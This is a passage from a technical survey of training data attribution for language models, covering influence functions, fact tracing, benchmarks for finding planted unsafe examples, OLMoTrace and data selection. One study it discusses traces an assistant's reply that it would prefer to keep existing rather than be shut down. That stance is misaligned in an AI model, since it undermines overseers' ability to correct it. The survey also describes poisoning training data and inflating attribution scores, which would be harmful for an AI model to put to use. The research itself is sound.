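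The tests also assume that the examples most like the query are the ones that influenced the model's response. Li and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning on the examples that each method selected in the class tests. The similarity method's choices gave better models for emotions and sentence transformations, and all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic. This shows that the chosen examples were good to train on, but not that the model would have behaved differently without them.

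#### Why the gradient methods failed

One of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that damping outweighs the Hessian. They argue that if only a few directions have any curvature, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and methods that use the Hessian reduce to comparing gradients. Consistent with this, LiSSA and the plain gradient product gave nearly identical results. But the argument is incomplete, because the examples' gradients may lie in exactly those few curved directions. In a direction with a curvature of 10, with λ at 0.1, I/λ would overstate the response about a hundredfold.

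Another explanation is that fine-tuning never clearly converges. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

Their most basic objection is that a change in parameters needn't correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance as fine-tuning on harmful data, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient and so depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

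#### What later work changed

Some of the failure probably came from how the scores were combined. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that Li and colleagues averaged scores over all the model's layers, which lets a layer with very large scores dominate the average. They instead ranked the training examples within each layer and added up the ranks, or had each layer vote for its lowest-scoring examples. Both methods often beat averaging, and the middle attention layers gave better scores than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. They tested this by adding noise to standard language-understanding data sets and retraining without the lowest-scoring 30% of examples, so the results may not hold for harmful answers or backdoors.

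### Tracing facts

Fact tracing uses a fact that the model can complete as a query to search for the training text behind it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole training corpus of 365 million passages, containing 160 billion tokens. A typical query was "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

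Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each passage and on the query.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size during training, so that a few parameters with huge gradients don't dominate.
3. Shorten the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Correct for curvature, reducing the directions that all the queries share, such as those that reflect the question's template.
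5. Scale every shortened gradient to length one and take dot products.

The stored gradients fill 87 terabytes, but the same store serves every query.

Chang and colleagues used a second model to check whether each top passage stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one extra step on each passage separately and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and with Gecko, which compares numerical summaries of meaning.

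| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar without steps 4 and 5 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the prediction. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than TrackStar's choices did (0.52% against 0.90%).

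Some of TrackStar's passages give indirect support. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Others match only a name or a common answer, and a few look like plain errors. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, for example, the top passage was an advertisement for a comedy and gaming podcast.

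The training-step measure favours gradient methods to some extent, because one small step changes the prediction by roughly the product of the two gradients. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage once more after training. If the model learned early on that Munich is in Germany, the passage it learned this from would have little effect now.

Scaling the gradients to length one made the largest difference. Without it, long, irrelevant passages ranked first because their gradients were large. The gradient methods that Li and colleagues tested did not scale gradients this way, which may be another reason they performed poorly.

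Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model called him an actor. In these cases, the test would need correcting.

TrackStar doesn't always outperform text search. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced whole sentences that it generated. One training step on the ten passages that BM25 ranked highest changed a sentence's probability by 57% on average. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 9%, the same as ten random passages. Berdoz and colleagues counted both increases and decreases and left out TrackStar's correction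 for shared directions, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Their own method briefly trains one copy of the model towards the generated sentence and another away from it, then ranks training passages by how much their losses differ between the two copies. The ten passages it ranked highest changed the probability by 78%. They also retrained a model on literary texts, leaving out the highest-ranked passages. Removing their method's choices raised the loss most, but they tested only four sentences.

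### The DATE-LM benchmark

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler baselines at finding unsafe training examples, tracing facts and choosing training data, and found that no method was best at all three tasks.

The safety task has fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version also includes conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style, but a developer would want to keep them. The score below is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, and random guessing scores below 0.01. The similarity and gradient results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

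| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, gradients scaled to length one | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The refusals caused errors in the attribution methods and representation similarity, but hardly affected the classifiers. The difficulty of a test with planted examples therefore depends on how closely the other training examples resemble the planted ones, and most real training sets contain many close matches.

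The format of the planted examples also affects how well a method finds them. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS scored a perfect 1.00 on unsafe examples from JailbreakBench, which are highly uniform, but 0.39 on those from ToxicChat, which come from real conversations. A broad harmful trait may be even harder to trace, because it could come from many dissimilar examples that each have a small effect.

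The queries behind the scores above were unsafe answers taken from the same data sets as the planted examples. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's own unsafe answers instead, LESS's score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.00 to 0.002. This is the most worrying result for debugging, because a developer investigating a complaint usually has only the model's own answer to start from.

They also removed the 30 examples each method ranked highest and retrained. Before removal, Llama 3.1 gave answers with the most unsafe grade 41% of the time on ToxicChat prompts. This fell to 23% with LESS, 27% with Wildguard and 29% with representation similarity. But the rate was 32% for a model trained with none of the 97 unsafe examples. Removing 30 examples is unlikely to make the model safer than removing all of them, so the differences between the methods may be mostly noise.

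#### Facts that share no words with the query

Text search does well in many fact-tracing tests because the right passage repeats the query's words. On one such test, BM25 found 87% of the supporting examples within its top 50 results, while LESS found 4%. Jiao and colleagues built a version of the test that removes this advantage. For each of 20 answers, they made half the training examples false in the same way, for instance by replacing "Microsoft" with "Google". The query was a related question that the fine-tuned model answered with the false name.

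For Llama 3.1, BM25 now found 31% of the false examples within its top 50, while representation similarity and gradient similarity (the gradient product after scaling to length one) each found 63%. Jiao and colleagues deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each answer and retrained. The model still gave the false answer 20% of the time after removal by representation similarity, but only 1% after removal by gradient similarity. They had selected queries that the model always answered falsely, so retraining alone might lower both figures. The gap still suggests that two methods can detect false examples equally well but differ greatly in how much removing their choices changes the model's answers.

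The best method for choosing data to continue pretraining a one-billion-parameter model was a simple classifier that rates how educational a text is. It averaged 50.6% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 49.8% for random selection. Gradient similarity averaged 50.3% and used eleven times the compute of random selection.

### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) used Wikipedia edits by a volunteer group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. The group had made 125 edits adding sourced material on animal welfare to 115 pages, many of them about companies and politicians. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 118 of the edited sections and 118 random pieces of other Wikipedia text, then used MAGIC to find which of the 236 documents most affected the loss on two sets of queries.

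For 80 queries about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits. This happened in all five runs, each with a different training order. For 90 general queries about the same organisations and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, four to six of the top ten were advocacy edits, as expected by chance.

The influence was therefore specific to the topic, and the general queries make it unlikely that the edits ranked highly just because they were longer or better written. But the comparison documents weren't about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have ranked as highly. Brazilek and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with animal-welfare text by other writers.

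They conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its topic. The experiment supports this for a model fine-tuned on data that was half advocacy edits. In pretraining, the same edits would be a tiny fraction of billions of documents, so their effect could be far smaller. Also, the experiment measured the loss on particular text, which may not reflect what a chatbot would tell a user about animal welfare.

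### People who manipulate the data or the scores

Unlike planted errors, an attacker can adapt to the detection method. Koh and Liang used influence functions to poison training images for a classifier of dogs and fish. They attacked each test image separately, and for 57% of those the model had classified correctly, they could flip the prediction by changing a single training image too slightly for a person to notice. Someone debugging the model could inspect such an image at the top of the ranking and see nothing wrong.

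People may try to manipulate attribution scores that determine who gets paid. In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends the resulting parameter updates to a server, which may also estimate how much each participant contributed. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed that one participant can inflate its score by adding a small amount of synthetic data, designed to rate highly under the scoring rule while keeping the participant's updates similar to everyone else's.

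The attack worked across several data sets, models and scoring rules, and the shared model stayed about as accurate as before, so monitoring accuracy wouldn't reveal it. In one example, most honest participants received a smaller share of the credit. If the server divided payments according to those shares, those participants would earn less even though their data hadn't changed.

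## Tracing the outputs of real language models

To trace an ordinary answer from a large language model, researchers rank real training text by its estimated influence on the answer and read the highest-ranked passages. They have no planted examples to look for. They can rarely retrain a model of this size, so they usually cannot prove what it would have done without a particular piece of text. Tracing mostly identifies plausible sources for particular answers and general patterns across many answers.

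### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae, Cem Anil and others carried out the founding study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, at the AI company Anthropic in 2023. Until then, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. The study used four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, according to Anthropic's plain summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). It measured how training passages influence the log-probability of a given reply, so a passage with a positive influence score makes the reply more likely.

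EK-FAC made the curvature correction feasible at this scale. But the score also needs a gradient for every training passage under consideration, and researchers normally had to compute those gradients again for each query. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work in two ways:

- TF-IDF filtering is a word search that gives more weight to rare words. It shortlists the passages that share the most distinctive words with the query, and only those passages need gradients.
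- Query batching stores the gradients of dozens of queries in compressed form. Each passage's gradient is then compared with all of them at once, so a single pass through the text serves every query.

Batching can find passages that filtering would discard because they share no words with the query. But the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they expect they missed some passages more influential than the ones they found.

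#### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, a person tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages all shared short runs of words with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. The next passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

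The models differed in a similar way on a mathematical word problem. The smallest model's top passage shared the word "clip" with the problem, while the largest model's top passage explained the reasoning for a comparable problem.

These results suggest that larger models learn ideas that are less tied to particular wording. But this evidence depends on a reader judging that dying of thirst is related to being switched off, and a reader looking for a theme can often find one. A test with translations is more convincing because it fixed the passages in advance and compared numbers, so nobody had to interpret the passages. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten English passages that ranked highest for the original influenced the translations. The influence was considerably stronger in larger models.

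A small fraction of the passages accounted for most of the influence on a typical reply. But no single passage had nearly enough influence to explain a whole sentence, so the models did not seem to be reciting a few sources. On average, influence was spread about evenly over the layers. It depended more on themes in the middle layers and more on exact wording in the first and last layers.

#### Word order

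Influence fell to nearly zero when a passage contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order. For example, if the query asks for the name of the first president of the United States, a passage that mentions the office and then the name can be influential, but one that gives the name first has almost no influence. This makes sense for a model that learns by predicting the next word, because the second passage trains it to predict the office from the name.

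Later in 2023, fine-tuning experiments by Lukas Berglund and colleagues supported this tracing result by showing the same asymmetry, which they called the reversal curse. Models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to produce A when asked about B.

Most of the other patterns have no such support. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the small adjustment to a trained model that Bae and colleagues described, rather than against retraining. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also left out the attention layers.

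A fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply to the shutdown query, but the search covered only pretraining text. If the assistant had learned to talk this way during fine-tuning, the ranking would still have contained only pretraining passages.

### Retrieving an answer or applying a procedure

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) used influence functions to study how models solve simple mathematical problems. If a model retrieves a memorised answer, a few documents containing that answer should be very influential. If it instead applies a general procedure, many documents should each have a small influence, and the same documents should help with other problems of the same kind.

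They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that were trained on the same data. Ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one query would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from across pretraining, about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered linear equations, the slope of a line between two points, and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. Each model received only the kinds of problem that it solved at least 80% of the time.

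| Result | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but ranked outside the top 500, so the answers to reasoning questions weren't simply missing from the sample. The documents that ranked highly for slope questions included an exam question about slopes and a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line.

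#### The same documents for different numbers

In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one reasoning question predicted its influence on other questions of the same type. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.003 would be highly significant, so the size of the correlations matters more than the significance that Ruis and colleagues stress. The correlation was largest for slope questions in the 35-billion-parameter model.

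A more serious concern is that an influence score is calculated from the query's gradient, so two similarly worded questions could produce similar rankings whatever the model had learned. Ruis and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Most of these showed no correlation, which is good evidence that similar wording alone does not explain the result. However, some of the correlation among the real questions seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

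Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. This fits the idea that, for reasoning, the models use a procedure learned from many sources. But in the 35-billion-parameter model, the highest-ranked documents unexpectedly accounted for a larger share of total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise. For the question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

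They also consider whether the models rely on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the top documents were so relevant, and partly because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. These arguments are reasonable, but the sample can't rule out that the models rely on such documents.

#### What training experiments add

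In their one retraining check, Ruis and colleagues removed influential examples from a fine-tuning set and trained the smaller model again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples or examples chosen by gradient similarity, which supports using the method on fine-tuning data. Their main conclusion is about procedural documents in the pretraining data, and they did not test it by removing those documents.

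*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training a model on abstract, structured data before ordinary pretraining helped it learn from language, code and mathematics afterwards. This supports the broader idea that practice with procedures can build general skills, but it doesn't test whether web pages about slopes taught Cohere's models to calculate slopes.

Ruis and colleagues count both descriptions of a procedure and examples of its use as procedural knowledge. The two may not be equally important, since only the worked examples proved essential in Lee and colleagues' removal experiment.

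Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could focus on high-quality data demonstrating procedures instead of trying to cover every case. They also found that code was heavily overrepresented among the most influential documents for reasoning. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as expected by chance. But code was similarly overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores, so we can't tell from the ranking whether training on more code would improve a model's reasoning.

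### Tracing a part of the model

Researchers can also trace how part of a model formed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen et al.) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Its main example was the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

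Chen and colleagues used the head's performance on a set of test sequences as φ in the influence formula, and computed the gradients and curvature only for the head's own parameters. They applied the formula to Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they scored all the data used in training while the heads were forming.

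They then reran that period of training with the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, either removed or duplicated. Removing them made the heads form later and duplicating them made the heads form sooner, while removing or duplicating randomly chosen examples had little effect. The scores had therefore identified examples that affected when the heads formed.

Many of these examples were repetitive text that a person might have thrown out as junk, such as XML files, LaTeX source, database rows and meaningless repeated characters.

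Models trained without the removed examples eventually reached similar head scores, so Chen and colleagues go too far in describing those examples as necessary for the heads to develop. The scores still rose noticeably when training ignored a random 95% of the examples. The heads seem to form on almost any ordinary text, and the top examples mainly affect how quickly they form.

The interventions also changed in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But repetitive text could improve the heads and in-context learning separately. Switching off the heads in a trained model would be a more direct test, because the training data would stay the same.

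The most useful result may be a method for generating new training data. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top-ranked examples and write code to generate similar text. Synthetic data based on the smallest model's rankings made induction heads form faster in the larger models too. This is close to what Matlin and colleagues want from attribution, because it produced a rule that worked on new data and in other models. For OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues only inspected the top-ranked text and did not retrain the models.

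#### Refusal without a known circuit

Many behaviours have no known head or circuit that could serve as the measurement. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, extended the approach to one such behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They summarised the behaviour in a simple formula and attributed changes in the formula to training examples:

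1. Split the model's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool whose features often respond to recognisable topics. Keep the 75 features whose activity differs most clearly between harmful and harmless requests.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from those features. Its coefficients are the "symbolic policy".
3. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, take one gradient step on that example alone and estimate how the coefficients change.

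The coefficients can change because the step altered the features that a request activates or the probability of refusal. One training example, which taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the association between violent requests and refusal, as intended. It also strengthened the association between questions about religious or ethnic groups and refusal, and weakened the association between requests about copyright and refusal.

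However, the formula is a weak summary of the model's behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it classified 69.6% correctly, while always guessing the more common outcome would get 68.0%. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful requests, where it classified 63.9% correctly against 50% for guessing. An example's effect on the formula could therefore differ a lot from its effect on the model.

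Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model after removing some of the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on all 200 examples had raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 74% to 97%, but the model also refused more harmless requests, and its overall accuracy fell from 85.0% to 79.5%. Removing examples automatically based on the method's scores gave 80.0% accuracy. When people reviewed the flagged examples and decided which to remove, accuracy was 84.0% and the model still refused 96% of harmful requests.

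The improvement from human review is a difference of nine out of 200 test prompts, with one training run per condition. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Habibi and colleagues did not compare their method with removing examples at random, so fine-tuning on fewer examples might have helped regardless of which ones they removed.

### Whether the methods agree

The choice of method can change which documents appear to be responsible. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five data sets. The comparison used 1,000 random documents for each fine-tuned model.

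They grouped the methods by the information each one uses: gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) from a separate model, or shared words. Methods from different groups mostly produced unrelated rankings. For example, the correlation between rankings from gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same group. Among pairs of methods from different groups, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. These patterns changed little across models and data sets.

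Schoenegger and Roth found almost no rank correlation on average between gradient similarity and influence functions, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. This suggests that the two methods rank documents similarly for some queries and in roughly the opposite order for others. Their predictor can use a method's scores in reverse, so its accuracy is high whenever two rankings are either similar or opposite. An accuracy of 80%, for instance, corresponds to a Kendall correlation (a measure based on pairs) of about 0.6 or −0.6. Where the rankings are opposite, the documents one method ranks as most helpful would be the ones the other ranks as most harmful. Schoenegger and Roth instead conclude that methods can agree about the relative importance of documents while disagreeing about the full ranking, but a ranking consists entirely of pairwise choices.

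Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is correct, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check. The disagreement still matters when researchers use a fast method to shortlist documents for a slower one. A word search, such as the TF-IDF filtering that Grosse and colleagues used, may discard the documents that a gradient method would have ranked first. Schoenegger and Roth recommend shortlisting with a method from the same group as the slower one. They also warn that someone could try several methods and report whichever one supports their claim.

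### Exact matches in trillions of words

Computing gradients for trillions of tokens is impractical for a tool that has to respond while a person waits. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster method, which looks for exact matches between a model's response and its training data. The tool was built for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The training data for the largest model contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

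The search uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the corpus is "the cat sat on the mat" and the response contains "the cat slept". In the index, "the cat slept" would fall between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, so the system needs only one lookup to find that it is "the cat".

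OLMoTrace then processes the matches as follows:

1. Look up the text starting at each position in the response, and discard any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. Keep the matches that are least likely by chance, judging by how common their words are. A response of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, keeps at most 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches and rank the documents with BM25, the search formula that Chang and colleagues compared with TrackStar.

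The most computation-heavy part, finding the matches and retrieving the documents, took an average of 4.5 seconds per response.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system found the same words in the training data. A reader can open the source and judge whether to trust it. Matching text in this way is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the response or as evidence for it. A page could repeat a claim to deny it, so the reader still has to check the context.

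In another example, a step in the model's solution to a competition mathematics problem was traced to an identical calculation in the training data. The model may have memorised that step, but a model that had learned to do the calculation could easily write the same thing.

Exact matching also fails when a model changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method, HST, on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely include a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many other documents share.

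#### Similar music

Similarity search can allow for such changes. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Pardo and Flores García, 2024) used audio embeddings to search the 5 million clips used to train the music generator VampNet, and checked the similarity measure with human listeners. The search requires the training audio but not the generator. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) used unlearning, a contributive method that requires access to the generator's internals.

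### When the model, the data or the computing power is out of reach

Most people who want to trace a commercial model's answers have neither its parameters nor the computing power to train a copy. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a substitute model could provide the attribution scores. They trained various substitutes on the target model's data, applied TRAK to each, and compared the scores with the results of retraining the target on 50 random subsets.

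| Target | Substitute | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller version | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Three-million-parameter GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

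A much smaller substitute can work nearly as well as a copy of the target if the designs are similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an outsider mainly needs to know the target's architecture family. Their results suggest this may not be enough, because ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9 but did worse than a simple convolutional network.

Zhang and colleagues queried the target and trained some substitutes to imitate its outputs. The imitation succeeded, but the attribution scores were about as accurate as before. Two models can give similar answers even when their gradients differ.

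They also tried to save computation by scoring the data without training on it first. For GPT-2, scores from the pretrained model reached an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. This could help developers select data before training. It also raises doubts about what the scores measure, since the pretrained model can't reflect any effects of fine-tuning. With an LDS this low, both sets of scores may mostly reflect general similarities among the documents.

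All these substitutes need the training data. Zhang and colleagues assume that outsiders have it, partly because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to disclose more about their data. But the Act requires only a summary, and attribution methods need the actual documents. An outsider who has only a suspected source can try membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training set. Even a correct result doesn't show whether the text influenced the answer, because a text can be in the training set and have no noticeable effect.

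## Choosing training data for performance: controlled training comparisons

A developer planning its next model can train models on different data and keep whichever choice works best, because it has the parameters, the data and the means to retrain. Outsiders who trace a commercial model's behaviour to its training data usually lack at least one of these. Methods for choosing data range from simple text filters to computing derivatives through a whole training run. Researchers disagree about whether the more elaborate methods justify the computing they need.

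### A search with a training run inside it

Let φ be the loss on a target set, a small collection of examples of what the next model should do well. The developer wants the data weights w that

minimise φ(A(w)).

This is a nested problem because training, which produces A(w), is itself a search for parameters θ with a low weighted loss Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(θ). The developer can affect the target loss only by changing the weights wᵢ.

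Weighting or repeating examples can produce models that no subset produces. Suppose again that the pool is {1, 2, 9} and the model predicts the weighted mean, and that the right answer to the target question is 3. The seven non-empty subsets predict 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 5, 5.5 and 9, so the lowest squared error that selection can reach is 1. Using the 1 and the 2 twice each and the 9 once gives 15/5 = 3, which has no error.

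Training on every subset is as impractical here as it is for exact Shapley values. Judging examples one at a time doesn't work either, because examples interact. In the earlier case of A, its copy A′ and the unrelated B, this method would select A and A′, although A and B do better together.

If a search adjusts hundreds of thousands of weights using only a few dozen target examples, it can succeed on those examples by fitting their quirks and still do little for the task they represent.

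### Ways to avoid the nested search

The simplest methods score each document without measuring how training on it would affect a model. A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable the text is (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token). Very unpredictable text is often garbled, so the developer discards it. A quality classifier is trained to distinguish trusted documents from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps the pages it rates highest. Neither score depends on what the new model will be used for.

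DoReMi (2023) sets one weight per source, such as books or code, which leaves far fewer numbers to choose than weighting each document. The developer trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model while shifting weight towards the sources where its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. The average weights from the second run set the mixture for the full-size model. This guards against poor performance on any one source, but it doesn't target a particular task. One weight per source is also coarse, since a source can contain documents with opposite effects.

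LESS, a method from 2024 for choosing fine-tuning data, does aim at a task. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, write its score for a training example z as

Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇φ(θₜ), Γ(z, θₜ)),

where t runs over saved checkpoints, ηₜ is the average learning rate and Γ is the direction that the Adam optimiser would use for z. A high score means that a step on z should lower the target loss. This is close to TracIn, with two changes. It accounts for Adam and, like TrackStar, it ignores the length of the gradients.

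DsDm applies datamodels to pretraining data. If a linear datamodel predicts the target loss, the k examples with the lowest coefficients form the set with the lowest predicted loss, so the best set can be found by sorting. DsDm estimates the coefficients with TRAK, which avoids the many training runs otherwise needed to fit them. The quality of the selection depends on the assumption that the effects of examples add up, which is false when some examples are copies of each other.

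All these methods choose the data before the main training run, whereas MATES, also from 2024, updates the choice during training. At intervals, the developer takes a trial training step on each document in a small sample and records how much the loss on a reference task changes. The developer then trains a small model to predict that change from a document's text, and uses its scores for the rest of the pool to choose the data for the next stage. Repeating the selection takes into account that a document's value depends on what the model has already learned.

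Matlin and colleagues summarise the published comparisons. On two large collections of web text, with models of 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters, selecting documents by their similarity to a reference corpus did no better than random selection, and neither did selecting them by similarity measured with off-the-shelf embeddings. Methods that use influence to control the data mixture during training improved results at matched compute in the settings tested, though some of the policies tried made results worse.

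A fair comparison of data selectors requires fixing everything except the data. DataComp does this for models that connect images and text, and DataComp-LM (2024) does it for language models by having every team select from the same pool of web text and train with the same recipes. The strongest filter in the DataComp-LM paper was a small text classifier. Such a classifier needs very little compute, which makes it a demanding baseline for attribution methods.

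### Metagradient descent

Engstrom and colleagues tackle the nested problem directly, by following the metagradient. On the toy pool, with a target of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Train with every weight at 1. The prediction is 4 and the squared error is 1.
2. Compute the metagradient of the error, which is −2 for the 1, −1.33 for the 2 and +3.33 for the 9.
3. Move each weight a tenth of that amount in the opposite direction, to 1.2, 1.13 and 0.67.
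4. Train again. The prediction is now 3.16, and one more round brings it to 3.02.

For real data sets, Engstrom and colleagues choose how many times each example appears. These counts must be whole numbers, so it isn't possible to take a derivative with respect to them. Instead, they train on the current data as usual, but at one chosen step k they add each example's loss to the objective, multiplied by an extra weight zᵢ set to zero. The zero weights leave training unchanged, but the derivative with respect to zᵢ still exists and estimates the effect of adding a little of example i. The REPLAY algorithm computes this derivative without storing every step of the run.

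They then add one to an example's count if its derivative is negative and subtract one if it is positive, never going below zero. They update only part of the data at a time because updating every count at once can increase the error. In the toy pool, updating all three counts gives two 1s, two 2s and no 9, which predicts 1.5 and raises the error to 2.25. Updating only the counts of the 1 and the 2 gives the correct prediction of 3.

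The stand-in measures the effect of adding data at a single step, which came late in training in both experiments (for instance, step 2,800 of 3,125). The estimated effect of an example that matters mainly at the start of training could therefore have the wrong sign.

#### Images with captions

The first experiment used the smallest track of DataComp, which has a pool of 12.8 million captioned images, though about a fifth of the image links no longer worked. DataComp scores each candidate data set by training a CLIP model on it to match images to captions, then averaging the model's results over 38 tests. After a few rounds, metagradient descent beat the previous leader, EcoDatum. Its final lead over EcoDatum was about as large as EcoDatum's lead over training on unfiltered data.

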